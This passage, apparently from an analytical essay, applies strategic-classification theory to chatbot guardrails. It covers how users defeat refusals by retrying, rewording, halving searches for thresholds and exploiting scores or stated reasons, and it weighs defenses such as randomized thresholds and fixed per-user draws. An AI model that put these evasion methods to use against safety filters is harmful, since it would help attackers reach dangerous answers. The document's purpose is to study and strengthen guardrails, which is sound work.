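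### How text differs from a credit score

Shifting the threshold only works if changing a request takes enough effort. If lowering the score by $d$ takes effort $kd$, users can lower it by up to $1/k$, and the operator has to set the threshold at $0.5 - 1/k$ to keep the dangerous requests out. That threshold is 0.3 at $k = 5$, but it falls to zero at $k = 2$, and the guardrail then refuses everything. Rewording a sentence takes seconds, and another language model can do it for the user, so $k$ could easily be that low for some requests.

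In the example, an answer was also worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that a harmless user whose request scores 0.45 would put at most 0.5 units of effort into getting an answer, while an attacker whose request scores 0.8 would put in up to 3. With the threshold at 0.3, the harmless user needs 0.75 units and gives up, while the attacker needs 2.5 and gets through.

Hardt and colleagues' game also differs from real use because nobody in it has to be refused. Users know the rule, so they either adapt before they send anything or don't bother. Real users often learn that they have crossed a threshold only when the guardrail refuses them, and then they can try again. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) repeats the game so that the operator can learn from one round to the next, but each person still responds in a single step to the rule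 in force. This leaves out users who keep rewording a refused request. It also leaves out the users in Kireyev's chat logs who got an answer by sending an empty message, since a random refusal can turn into an approval with almost no effort.

There is also no agreed way to measure the size of a change to a text, whereas the distance between two credit scores can be found by subtraction. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts how many characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. By that measure, asking which cleaning products give off "a poisonous gas" is two edits away from asking which give off "no poisonous gas", although the second question is about safety. A complete rewording that asks for the same thing could be a hundred edits away.

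*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares meanings instead. It converts the sentence before and after an edit into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar they are. This handles rewording better, but it still doesn't measure what the user gives up, because two requests can be close in meaning while only one gets a useful answer.

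The choice of measure affects what an operator can compute. Hardt and colleagues give a fast algorithm for measures that assign each input its own level of effort. For measures that behave like general distances, they prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP, an unsolved question in computer science.

Text fits the theory well in some ways. Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer can get past a filter by deleting the link to the malware, but then the message is pointless. Disguising a request to a chatbot has a similar drawback. If a user invents a false setting, the chatbot may give an answer that suits the setting but leaves out what the user wanted, so approval may lose most of its value.

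*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) applies the theory to written text. It models writers who don't want their work to look as if a language model wrote it. Each writer decides how much of the writing to leave to the language model and how much to edit afterwards. A detector penalizes any text that shows too much of a telltale trait, such as frequent use of the word "delve".

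Such a detector can provably make some writers hand in worse work, even if the trait it penalizes is a flaw. To avoid detection, some writers rely less on the model, so they also get less of its help with everything else. Others respond by using the model more, because they can edit out its worst habits and keep its strengths.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also looked at abstracts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. Since ChatGPT appeared, more words have risen and then fallen in frequency than in earlier periods of the past decade. This fits the idea that writers first adopted ChatGPT's vocabulary and then removed it once readers became suspicious. But the words may also have become less frequent because newer models use them less.

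### Testing the theory on language models

People rewording a request might well ask a chatbot for advice, though few would solve an optimization problem first. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested whether such advice leads to the behavior the theory predicts. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, each with a profile they could put effort into changing, such as by gaining education or reducing debt. Three OpenAI models recommended how to divide the effort. The models were given the setting but not the decision rule, whereas the theoretical agents responded to the rule itself.

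The table shows how much the average score rose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory reasonably approximates people who follow a language model's advice. This looks right for average scores in hiring, public assistance and law school. But the models' advice spread effort more evenly than the theory predicts, and it varied from person to person. When the models outperformed the theoretical agents, it was partly because they sometimes recommended more effort than the reward justified.

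In the loan setting, however, the theory doesn't fit. The theoretical agents put most of their effort into changing the number of property loans they held, which the lender's rule rewarded. GPT-5 mostly recommended reducing debt and earning more, which is sensible advice that the rule barely rewarded. The theoretical agents' behavior was nearly pure gaming, since it raised their real creditworthiness by only 0.001 when the lender's rule matched the truth. General knowledge seems able to replace knowledge of the rule only when the rule follows common sense.

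The study is weak evidence about refused users. It involved no real people. Its simulated people adjusted numbers in a profile instead of rewriting a request, and none of them received a verdict and tried again.

### A guardrail that learns from the requests it provokes

Operators don't always commit to one rule. Anthropic, for example, retrained Fable 5's biology classifier within months of launching the model. When an operator retrains a guardrail on recent requests, it uses requests that users wrote with the previous guardrail in mind. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as one case of performative prediction, where a prediction changes what it predicts.

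An operator who only reacts will end up with a different threshold from one who plans ahead. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.5, the users who start between 0.5 and 0.7 all send versions that score just under 0.5. If their original scores are evenly spread, the true probability of harm in this cluster averages 0.6. An operator who learns what those answers led to will lower the threshold slightly to refuse the cluster, and a new cluster will form just below the new threshold.

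An operator who keeps making small cuts stops at 0.4. The cluster then contains users who started between 0.4 and 0.6, with an average of 0.5, so refusing it would be as bad as answering it. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone. An operator who plans ahead goes straight to 0.3 and makes no mistakes. The operator who only reacts lets through the users between 0.5 and 0.6, but burdens fewer honest users. In their own model, Milli and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium never burdens honest people more than the Stackelberg solution does.

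*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, March 2026) models a guardrail that keeps retraining in this way. The guardrail is a fast filter that computes a weighted sum $\langle w, \xi \rangle$ of the entries in a request's embedding $\xi$. If the sum is positive, the request looks harmless to the filter. The label $y$ is +1 for a truly harmless request and −1 for a malicious one, so $y\langle w, \xi \rangle$ is positive whenever the filter is right.

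Each set of weights $w$ provokes its own mix of requests, and the operator retrains on a sample of that mix. The process is at rest when retraining gives back the same weights:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{\xi, y \,\sim\, w^*}\big(y\langle w, \xi\rangle \geq 1\big) \geq 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The filter $w^*$ has the smallest weights of any filter that correctly classifies, with a margin, at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the requests people send in response to $w^*$. Zhu and Han show that this is a Nash equilibrium between the operator and the attackers. It isn't a Stackelberg solution, because the operator doesn't anticipate how attackers will respond to the next filter.

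Their proof that retraining reaches such a point has two main conditions. The first is that when any two different filters are each retrained on the requests they provoke, the new filters are at most $K$ times as far apart as the old ones, for some fixed $K$ below 1. Retraining with perfect information then converges to a single filter. Ten rounds reduce the distance to that filter by a factor of about 1,000 if $K = 0.5$, but by only about two thirds if $K = 0.9$.

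The second condition is that the samples grow as retraining continues, so that random errors disappear. The samples can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

$K$ is small when changes to the filter have little effect on what users send, so the guarantee is weakest where users adapt most. The proof also assumes that some filter would meet the error limit by some margin, whatever requests users send in response to the current filter. This is a strong assumption when attackers can rewrite their requests freely.

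The part of the model that describes attackers also seems to contain a sign error. Attackers should want to raise $\langle w, \xi\rangle$, so that a malicious request looks harmless. But the formula has them maximize $y\langle w, \xi\rangle$ minus the cost of the change, and because $y$ is −1 for their requests, this makes them lower it. If $\xi_0$ is the original request, the result is

$$y\langle w, \xi\rangle = y\langle w, \xi_0\rangle + \alpha(\lVert w\rVert)\,\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

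where $\alpha$ is a positive function that sets how far attackers move. The last term is never negative, so the attackers in this formula make their requests *easier* to catch. Real evasion would subtract the term. The general convergence proof doesn't depend on the sign, but its application to guardrails does. If attackers can shift malicious requests far enough to mix with the harmless ones, there may be no filter that meets the error limit.

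Zhu and Han also ran a simulation that repeatedly retrained a linear filter on the embeddings of simulated prompts. The malicious prompts shifted in response to the filter, and both stabilized after a few rounds. The procedure can therefore converge under the chosen assumptions, but this isn't evidence of how real users respond to a guardrail, because the simulated attackers follow a fixed formula and never give up.

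A filter can also refuse many harmless requests before it converges, and the threshold it settles on may be a bad one. The threshold of 0.4 in the worked example is stable, but it lets through requests with a true probability of harm of almost 0.6.

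## What can a user learn from a plain yes or no?

A refused user usually has only a few verdicts to go on, while an operator who retrains a guardrail can study thousands of requests and find out what the answers led to. How useful those few verdicts are depends on whether the user wants to locate the threshold or get one request through. Getting a request through is usually easier, and it's all that most refused users need.

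### Halving the range

Suppose a guardrail has a fixed threshold between 0 and 1, and a user can write a request with any score they like. The user starts with a request that scores 0.5. A refusal means that the threshold is at or below 0.5, and an answer means that it is higher. Either way, the verdict rules out half of the range, and the user can aim the next request at the middle of what remains. If the threshold is 0.20, the search goes like this:

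| Score of the request | Verdict | Range left for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Refused | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Refused | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | Answered | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | Answered | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 0.2188 | Refused | 0.1875 to 0.2188 |
| 0.2031 | Refused | 0.1875 to 0.2031 |
| 0.1953 | Answered | 0.1953 to 0.2031 |

After seven verdicts, the user knows the threshold to within 0.01. In general, finding it to within $\eta$ takes $\lceil \log_2(1/\eta) \rceil$ verdicts, so three more would be enough for 0.001. No other method needs fewer verdicts in the worst case, according to *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010).

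Real users can't search this way because they don't know what their requests score. When the guardrail refuses the cleaning question and then answers a milder version, the score may have dropped from 0.30 to 0.15 with a threshold of 0.20, or from 0.90 to 0.70 with a threshold of 0.80. Users couldn't find the threshold's value by collecting more verdicts, because every verdict would stay the same if the operator halved the threshold and every score. They can learn only which requests fall on which side of the threshold.

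Halving also becomes unreliable if the verdicts are partly random. If the request that scored 0.5 was answered only by luck, the user would conclude that the threshold was above 0.5 and spend the other six requests searching the wrong half.

### Rules with many features

On a single scale, the threshold is a point. A real estimator responds to many features of a request, such as its topic, level of detail and stated purpose, so the boundary between refusal and approval depends on how those features combine. Twenty features with ten possible values each would give $10^{20}$ combinations.

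An adversary may not need to know the whole boundary. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how well an adversary can do with verdicts alone against a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the item if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters worked this way. The adversary starts with one flagged item, one item that passed, and a cost function

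$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|,$$

where $x^a$ is the version the adversary would most like to send and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The goal is to find a version that passes at the lowest possible cost.

For features that can take any numerical value, Lowd and Meek prove that the adversary can get as close to the lowest cost as desired. The number of verdicts needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, so doubling the features multiplies that number by a limited factor instead of squaring it. From the verdicts, the adversary learns how much each feature counts relative to the others, then changes only the feature that lowers the total most for its cost. The adversary never learns the absolute weights, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every verdict unchanged.

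Features that are either present or absent, such as a word in an email, are harder to learn about. Even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. But if the adversary counts every change equally, they can still find a version that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning the whole rule.

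Lowd and Meek tested this on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. A simulated spammer could change which words a message contained and see whether it got through. The median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 messages, depending on the filter and the list of words, and the longest took about 6.5 million. The median result differed from the ideal spam message by 10 to 34 words. These figures exclude the 16% of searches against one filter and 28% against the other in which the spammer never found a single change that affected the verdict.

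Nobody will reword a question 9,000 times by hand, but a program could if the operator set no limit on tries. Lowd and Meek add that knowing the subject can greatly reduce the number. Their other assumptions are harder to meet with a chatbot. The adversary has to know the features and be able to send any combination of them. Someone who rewords a sentence changes many features of its embedding at once, without knowing which. The classifier also has to be linear. If its rule can take any form, there may be only two versions that pass, and an adversary who knows the worse one can find the better one only by luck or by trying every combination of features. With 20 features that are each present or absent, that could take about a million tries.

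Nelson and colleagues relax the last assumption. Their proof covers classifiers for which either the flagged or the unflagged items form a convex set, meaning one that contains everything on a straight line between any two of its members. Under Lowd and Meek's type of cost function, an adversary can find a nearly optimal version with a polynomial number of verdicts, while mapping the whole boundary can take exponentially many. Requests in ordinary language probably don't form convex sets, so the guarantee may not apply to guardrails, but finding a nearly optimal version probably still takes far fewer verdicts than mapping the boundary.

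An adversary could also collect verdicts and use them to train a copy of the classifier. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from examples, an adversary can efficiently learn a nearly perfect copy from the classifier's verdicts. Copying the defender's rule is easier than learning the messy distinction between good and bad items, because a classifier of the same type can match the rule exactly.

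But "nearly perfect" refers to typical inputs, few of which may lie close to the boundary. A copy that agrees with a guardrail on 99% of ordinary requests could still disagree with it on most borderline ones, which are the ones a refused user cares about.

### Asking until something passes

A user who only wants an answer can keep trying without learning where the guardrail's threshold is. If each try has an independent 0.05 chance of passing, the chance of at least one answer in $N$ tries is $1 - 0.95^N$.

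| Tries | Chance of at least one answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

A guardrail that correctly refuses this request 95% of the time will therefore fail at least once for most people who ask 20 times. They don't have to learn anything from the refusals, and once an approach succeeds, they can often reuse it. The attacker in Google's report found a pretext that worked and used it for weeks.

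The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to pass, which is often wrong. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often language models gave different verdicts on the same harmful prompt. The researchers ran each prompt with five random seeds, which determine a model's random choices, and varied the temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts got both a refusal and an answer at a temperature of 0, and 12% to 24% did at a temperature of 1. A few of these differences came from inconsistent judging of the replies. The models refused most prompts every time.

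The same average pass rate can lead to very different results when users retry. If every request has a 5% chance of passing on each try, 5% of users succeed on the first try and 64% succeed within 20. If instead one request in ten passes half the time and the rest never pass, 5% of users still succeed on the first try, but only about 10% succeed within 20, because retrying doesn't help the other 90%. Different wordings of the same question probably fall somewhere between these cases, since their scores will be similar but not identical.

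A run of refusals can help users tell a request that occasionally passes from one that never will. Suppose a user initially thinks it equally likely that each try has a 5% chance of passing and that the request will never pass. After 20 refusals, the probability that the request can pass falls to about 26%, and after 60 it is about 4%. The user still doesn't know where the threshold is, but has good reason to stop.

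### A threshold that users can't aim at

Users can game a fixed threshold because they can stop just below it. If the operator picks the threshold at random, users no longer know where to stop.

This helps most when users lose little by changing their requests. Suppose a user gains 1 from an answer and loses only $d$ by lowering a request's score by $d$. Lowering a score from near 1 to near 0 is then still worthwhile, so everyone gets past any fixed threshold above 0, while a threshold of 0 refuses everyone. If the original scores are accurate and evenly spread, and the operator wants to refuse requests that are at least 50% likely to cause harm, every fixed threshold wrongly decides half of all requests.

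Now suppose the operator draws the threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A request that scores $p$ gets an answer with probability $1-p$. Lowering the score by 0.3 raises the chance of an answer by 0.3, but making that change also reduces the user's payoff by 0.3, so nobody has a reason to do it. The guardrail gives the wrong verdict on a quarter of all requests instead of half.

Braverman and Garg give an even simpler example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. Half of the applicants are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant gives up 0.5 to look qualified. Every fixed rule is right about only half of the applicants, because if it accepts those who look qualified, all the others will imitate them. A random rule that accepts everyone who looks qualified, and anyone else with probability 0.5, can be right 75% of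 the time. Unqualified applicants then gain nothing overall by imitating, because it raises their chance of acceptance by only 0.5 and they give up 0.5 to do it.

A guardrail that copied this rule would answer half of the requests that looked harmful, which no operator would accept. The same calculation also works if the guardrail refuses everything that looks harmful and answers a random half of what looks harmless. Disguising a request would again raise the chance of an answer by 0.5 at a cost of 0.5. The verdicts would again be right 75% of the time, but all the mistakes would now be refusals of harmless requests.

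According to Braverman and Garg, gaming may make a fixed threshold less accurate if the scale ends before the operator can move the threshold far enough, or if some changes take users no effort. Random rules can help in both situations. In other cases, the operator can shift a fixed threshold to allow for gaming, as in the earlier example, where lowering a score by $d$ took $5d$ of effort and a threshold of 0.3 made no mistakes.

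Even there, a random threshold does better once the effort of honest users counts. With evenly spread scores, the threshold of 0.3 made a fifth of all users give up half the value of their answer on average, a loss of 0.10 per user. A threshold drawn evenly from between 0.4 and 0.6 gives nobody a reason to change their request and is wrong about 5% of requests, a loss of 0.05. Braverman and Garg prove a general version of this for a single scale. If $f(x)$ is the chance of acceptance and $c(x,x')$ the cost of a change, accuracy minus honest people's effort can always reach its maximum under a rule that satisfies

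$$f(x') - f(x) \leq c(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

Under such a rule, no change is worth making. The proof assumes that looking worse takes no effort and that a detour never takes less effort than the direct route.

A random rule works only if the operator sticks to it. Once users stop gaming the guardrail, its scores are no longer distorted, and the operator could get more verdicts right by refusing everything that scores 0.5 or higher. Users would soon notice and start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one, the operator will be tempted to switch to a fixed rule in this way. The law may also forbid random verdicts in some fields, because two people with identical applications could get different results.

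They suggest adding noise to the information instead of the rule. If unqualified applicants look qualified half of the time anyway, a fixed rule that accepts everyone who looks qualified is right 75% of the time, and imitation is again not worthwhile. Noise can also make the results fairer. In one of their models, a single fixed threshold is less accurate for a minority group whether its members adapt more easily or less easily than the majority. If there is enough noise that nobody adapts, the threshold is equally accurate for both groups. Many guardrails may already have some of this noise, since an estimator that reads ordinary language will make mistakes.

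Braverman and Garg's results apply only to features on a single scale. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) covers any number of features and any kind of classifier. The best random rule can't be worse than the best fixed one, since the operator can always put all the probability on one classifier. Geary and Gouk argue that the best random rule is strictly better if the best fixed classifiers still make mistakes and two of them are so different that the best way to game one won't work on the other.

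For example, one classifier might rely on a request's stated purpose and another on how much detail it asks for. Suppose gaming either one takes 0.6 units of effort, gaming both takes 1.2, and an answer is worth 1 unit to the user. If the operator always uses the same classifier, every refused user will game it and get an answer. If the operator flips a coin between them, gaming one gives only a 0.5 chance of an answer, which isn't worth 0.6, and gaming both takes more effort than an answer is worth, so users stop gaming the guardrail.

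This is an improvement if most of those users meant harm. But the proof assumes that users who game the wrong classifier always reduce the number of mistakes, which is false when harmless users also have to adapt. Suppose six out of ten refused users are harmless and the two classifiers can't tell them from the other four. With one fixed classifier, all ten adapt and get answers, which makes four mistakes. With the coin flip, nobody adapts and the guardrail refuses all ten, which makes six. The operator would make fewer mistakes by staying with one classifier, even though both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold.

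Good classifiers also tend to agree with each other, which limits the protection a defender gets from choosing between them by coin flip. Vorobeychik and Li model an attacker who finds an input that gets past one of two classifiers. If the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs, the attack still succeeds against an even coin flip with probability $1 - \Delta/2$, which is 95% when they disagree on 10% of inputs. An even coin flip is still the best mixture against such targeted attacks, however accurate each classifier is. Against attackers who manipulate inputs indiscriminately, the defender usually does best by always using the more accurate classifier.

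### A new draw for every try

In Geary and Gouk's setting, the operator draws a new classifier for every prediction and each user requests only one prediction, but a chatbot user can ask again.

If the threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 on every try, a request with a 0.95 probability of harm has a 0.05 chance of an answer each time. It will get one within 20 tries 64% of the time and within 60 tries 95% of the time. A request with a 0.80 probability of harm gets an answer within ten tries 89% of the time. Users can get these answers by resending the same words, without disguising anything. The coin flip between two classifiers fails even sooner. Giving up 0.6 for a 0.5 chance wasn't worthwhile, but it becomes worthwhile when a second try raises the chance to 0.75.

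An attacker can get past a randomized classifier by submitting the same input repeatedly. If the classifier makes new random choices on each try and is right about the input with probability $p$, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which shrinks with every try. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. A classifier that reuses the same random choices gives the same verdict however often the attacker asks.

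They tested this on a defense for image classifiers that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Even with 100 copies per vote, the defense did worse against repeated attempts than a version that used the same noise every time. Reusing the noise lowered accuracy in another of their tests, where attackers knew how the defense worked and could tailor their images to it. In that test, one defense classified 88% of images correctly with fresh noise but only 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%.

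The same remedy works for text. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a system that detects requests the model would refuse if it always chose the most likely next word, and returns that same refusal every time. As the temperature rose, the share of requests that got a coherent answer in at least one of ten replies grew much more slowly than with ordinary sampling. In Kireyev's chat logs, by contrast, every reply was a new draw, which helped the users who got answers by sending empty messages.

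But keeping one threshold for each user isn't enough. The user would learn from a refusal that their threshold is no higher than the request's score, and each milder version would test the same fixed number again. In the earlier example, where a user gives up $d$ to lower a score by $d$, suppose the guardrail refuses a request that scores 0.8. The threshold must lie between 0 and 0.8, so the user can now give up 0.4 to lower the score by 0.4 and have a 0.5 chance of an answer, which makes gaming worthwhile again.

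The guardrail therefore has to reuse the same draw whenever the same user sends a request with the same meaning. If it recognizes every rewording of the cleaning question and repeats its first verdict, neither resending nor rewording the question helps the user.

A fixed draw also hurts harmless users. If the guardrail draws its threshold evenly from between 0 and 1, it refuses one in ten requests that score 0.10, and under a fixed draw the refused users can do nothing about it. With a new draw for every try, 99% of users with such requests would have an answer by the second try. But the guardrail can't give them another chance without also giving one to everybody else.

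An operator who picks a rule at random could also tell users which rule was drawn before they respond. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that this can help an operator who learns from one user at a time while an adversary chooses who comes next. The paper measures regret, the number of mistakes the operator makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Regret can grow in proportion to the number of users when they know only the probability of each rule, but it can grow more slowly when they know which rule was drawn.

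Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, reduce the growth of regret to roughly the square root of the number of users. For a million users, regret would be in the thousands instead of the hundreds of thousands, depending on the details. They group Braverman and Garg's model with those that keep the draw hidden. The two results are compatible because Braverman and Garg assume an operator who already knows the population and doesn't have to learn about it from an adversary's choices.

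Revealing the draw helps because the operator can then predict how users will respond. In Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithms, the operator also occasionally approves everyone, so nobody has a reason to change anything and the operator sees honest inputs. A bank might be able to afford this with small loans. A guardrail doing the same would have to answer every request that arrived at those times, including the most dangerous ones.

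### When two wordings are one request

The attackers that Lucas and colleagues studied resubmit exactly the same input, which a computer can detect by comparing characters. For a fixed draw to stop users who reword their requests, the guardrail must also detect when two different texts are requests for the same thing.

Counting edits is as bad a way to judge whether two requests are the same as it is to measure the effort manipulation takes. Comparing embeddings works better, but it gives only a degree of similarity, so the operator still has to decide how similar two requests must be to count as one.

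If the operator sets this cutoff too low, the guardrail will repeat old refusals to people who have changed what they are asking for. The user who gives up on the cleaning question and asks what to do after breathing in fumes is asking something safer, but the two questions share a topic and several words. A guardrail that treated them as one request would refuse the safer question, even though it was meant to encourage that kind of change. If the operator sets the cutoff too high, the guardrail will treat ordinary rewording as a new request and make a new draw.

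No cutoff avoids both problems, because small changes add up. Each version of a question can be almost identical to the one before, but the tenth can ask for something quite different from the first. Wherever the operator sets the cutoff, some nearly identical wordings will fall on opposite sides of it. The cutoff is thus another threshold, and users who keep rewording will sometimes cross it without knowing it exists.

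Imperfect recognition still slows people down. Suppose the guardrail recognizes nine out of ten rewordings and repeats its refusal, while each unrecognized one has a new 0.05 chance of passing. The chance per rewording falls to 0.005. The chance that at least one of sixty rewordings passes then falls from 95% to 26%, and a user needs about 600 rewordings to get back to 95%. This assumes that the guardrail misses rewordings at random. If a user finds a kind of rewording that it always misses, each attempt of that kind has a 0.05 chance again.

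The guardrail also has to recognize the user. Someone who opens a second account, or asks a friend to send the request, gets a new draw. The operator could prevent this by tying the draw only to the request's meaning, so that everyone who asks the same question gets the same verdict. But then the rule would no longer be random from the users' point of view, and one person could find out which questions pass and tell everyone else.

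## Does a score or an explanation teach more than a plain refusal?

A score or an explanation usually teaches more than a plain refusal, because graded feedback can show a user that a change helped even though the guardrail still refused the request. Suppose a user lowers a request's score from 0.45 to 0.25 when the threshold is 0.20. With yes-or-no feedback, the user gets the same refusal twice and may undo a change that was working. A user who can see the score knows to keep the change.

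### Counting the tries

Suppose a request scores 0.45, the threshold is 0.20, and the user can think of ten changes. Three of them lower the score by 0.10 each and the other seven don't affect it, but the user doesn't know which are which. The request passes only with all three score-lowering changes, which bring it down to 0.15, since any two leave it at 0.25. Each of the ten changes also makes the answer less useful, so the user doesn't want to make more than three.

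There are 120 ways to choose three changes out of ten. A user who sees only verdicts may need up to 120 tries, and about 60 on average, because 119 of the combinations get the same refusal and each refusal rules out just one. A user who sees scores can make one change at a time, note which three lower the score, and then combine them, which takes 11 tries at most.

A coarse grade teaches more than a plain refusal but less than a score. Suppose the user sees only "high risk" for scores of 0.30 or more and "medium risk" for scores between 0.20 and 0.30. The user can no longer see the effect of a single useful change, but any combination with two useful changes gets "medium". A user who picks combinations at random will find one that gets "medium" after about five tries on average, and then at most 21 combinations are left.

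Seeing scores gives almost no advantage once the user has an example that passes. Suppose the user accepts one useless answer and makes all ten changes at once, which brings the score down to 0.15. The user can then undo the changes one by one and put back any whose removal causes a refusal. After ten more verdicts, only the three useful changes remain. That makes 11 tries, the same as with scores. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers also started with a message that had passed, so they could make progress with verdicts alone.

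Real scores probably don't add up this neatly. If two changes work only together, testing them one at a time will miss them, and even a user who sees every score will need more than 11 tries.

### The least number of tries

Information theory limits how much any user, however clever, can learn from a reply. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict carries much less than that when the user expects a refusal. In the counting example, the first combination has a 1 in 120 chance of passing, so its verdict carries about 0.07 bits. Its score carries about 1.5 bits because it shows how many of the three changes were useful.

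Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn this into a minimum number of tries. Suppose a user wants to work out something hidden about a system and be wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If one reply can reveal at most $I$ bits about it, the number of tries $N$ satisfies

$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

For an error of 1%, this gives:

| Information per try | Least number of tries |
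|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 67 |
| 0.5 bits | 14 |
| 1 bit | 7 |

Doubling the information in each reply halves the minimum number of replies a user needs. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% raises that minimum by only half, so the information in each reply matters more than how certain the user wants to be.

The bound assumes that the hidden fact doesn't change during the search, and that any randomness in a reply is independent of that fact and of earlier exchanges. It allows users to base each try on earlier replies.

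The simpler formula also requires the hidden fact to have many possible values. For $K$ equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin give a more exact minimum of $\big((1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1\big)/I$ tries. At an error of 1%, the simpler formula follows from this only if $K$ is about 210 or more. It also works roughly for a position on a scale, where its seven tries at 1 bit each match the seven verdicts that the halving search needed to find a threshold to within 0.01. Kaneko and Baldwin also state the simpler formula for yes-or-no facts, but it can't hold there, because a user can settle such a fact with one clear reply worth one bit, not the seven tries the formula requires.

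The counting example has 120 combinations and requires the more exact version of the bound, which gives a minimum of 84 tries at 0.07 bits per verdict. The user would need 119 tries for a 99% chance of success, so the bound is fairly close but optimistic. It also limits only what users can learn, and someone who wants a single answer may still get it by luck on the first try.

In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments on seven language models, automated attackers that adapted to earlier replies needed about half as many attempts when each reply revealed twice as much.

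### Categories, reasons, questions and partial answers

Other kinds of graded feedback reveal different things. In the counting example, the user starts with 120 possible combinations. The table shows how many remain after the first refusal, depending on what feedback comes with it.

| What the user sees | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| A plain refusal | 120 |
| A moral objection | 120 |
| A reason that names one useful change | 36 |
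| A category that points to five of the ten changes | 10 |
| A reason that names all three useful changes | 1 |

The category given with a refusal can teach the user a lot the first time. Seeing the same category again adds nothing, but if it changes or disappears, the user learns that they have dealt with one problem and still have another. A score gives the user new information with every try.

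Reasons vary the most in how much they teach users. The ethical reasons that Li and colleagues found in most refusals probably reveal little about which change to a request would help. A more specific reason could reveal much more if it is accurate, but a language model can produce a plausible reason that has little to do with what triggered the refusal. A user who believes it will waste effort on the wrong change.

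A clarifying question shows the user which missing information could affect the verdict. If the chatbot asks why someone wants to know about cleaning products, the user learns that the purpose matters, and a dishonest user can invent one. Asking *what* the user wants to know is safer, such as which bottles to keep apart or what to do after breathing in fumes. Lying doesn't help much then, because the chatbot answers only the question the user chooses.

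A partial answer shows which parts of a request are acceptable. The chatbot might explain how to store cleaning products safely without naming the dangerous mixtures, and the user can see what is missing. But a partial answer also reduces what the user could gain from trying again. In the earlier example, an answer was worth 1 and lowering a score by $d$ lost the user $5d$, so a user would lower a score by up to 0.20. If a partial answer provides 0.7 of the value, only 0.3 is left to gain, and the user will lower the score by at most 0.06.

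The partial answer may give someone who wants to store the bottles safely everything they need, so they stop asking, while someone who wants to hurt somebody gets almost nothing from it and has as much reason to continue as before. If many harmless users stop, a larger share of those who keep trying will mean harm, which might make the harmful users easier to spot.

### Explanations that stay away from the boundary

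Organisations can explain a rule by publishing examples of its decisions. A bank might release anonymous loan applications and show which ones it approved. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, suggest withholding examples close to the boundary between approval and rejection. Applicants then get some idea of how the rule works but can't tell exactly where the boundary is.

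In their model, an applicant considers every rule that fits the published examples. The expected gain from changing an application $x$ into $x'$ is

$$\pi(x, x') = \Pr(x' \text{ passes}) - \Pr(x \text{ passes}),$$

where the probabilities are taken over those rules. The applicant makes the change only if $\pi$ is greater than some level $\kappa$, which allows for effort and dislike of risk. The organisation withholds examples within a distance $\alpha$ of the boundary. It looks for the smallest $\alpha$ that keeps $\pi$ at or below $\kappa$ for every change that would alter the verdict.

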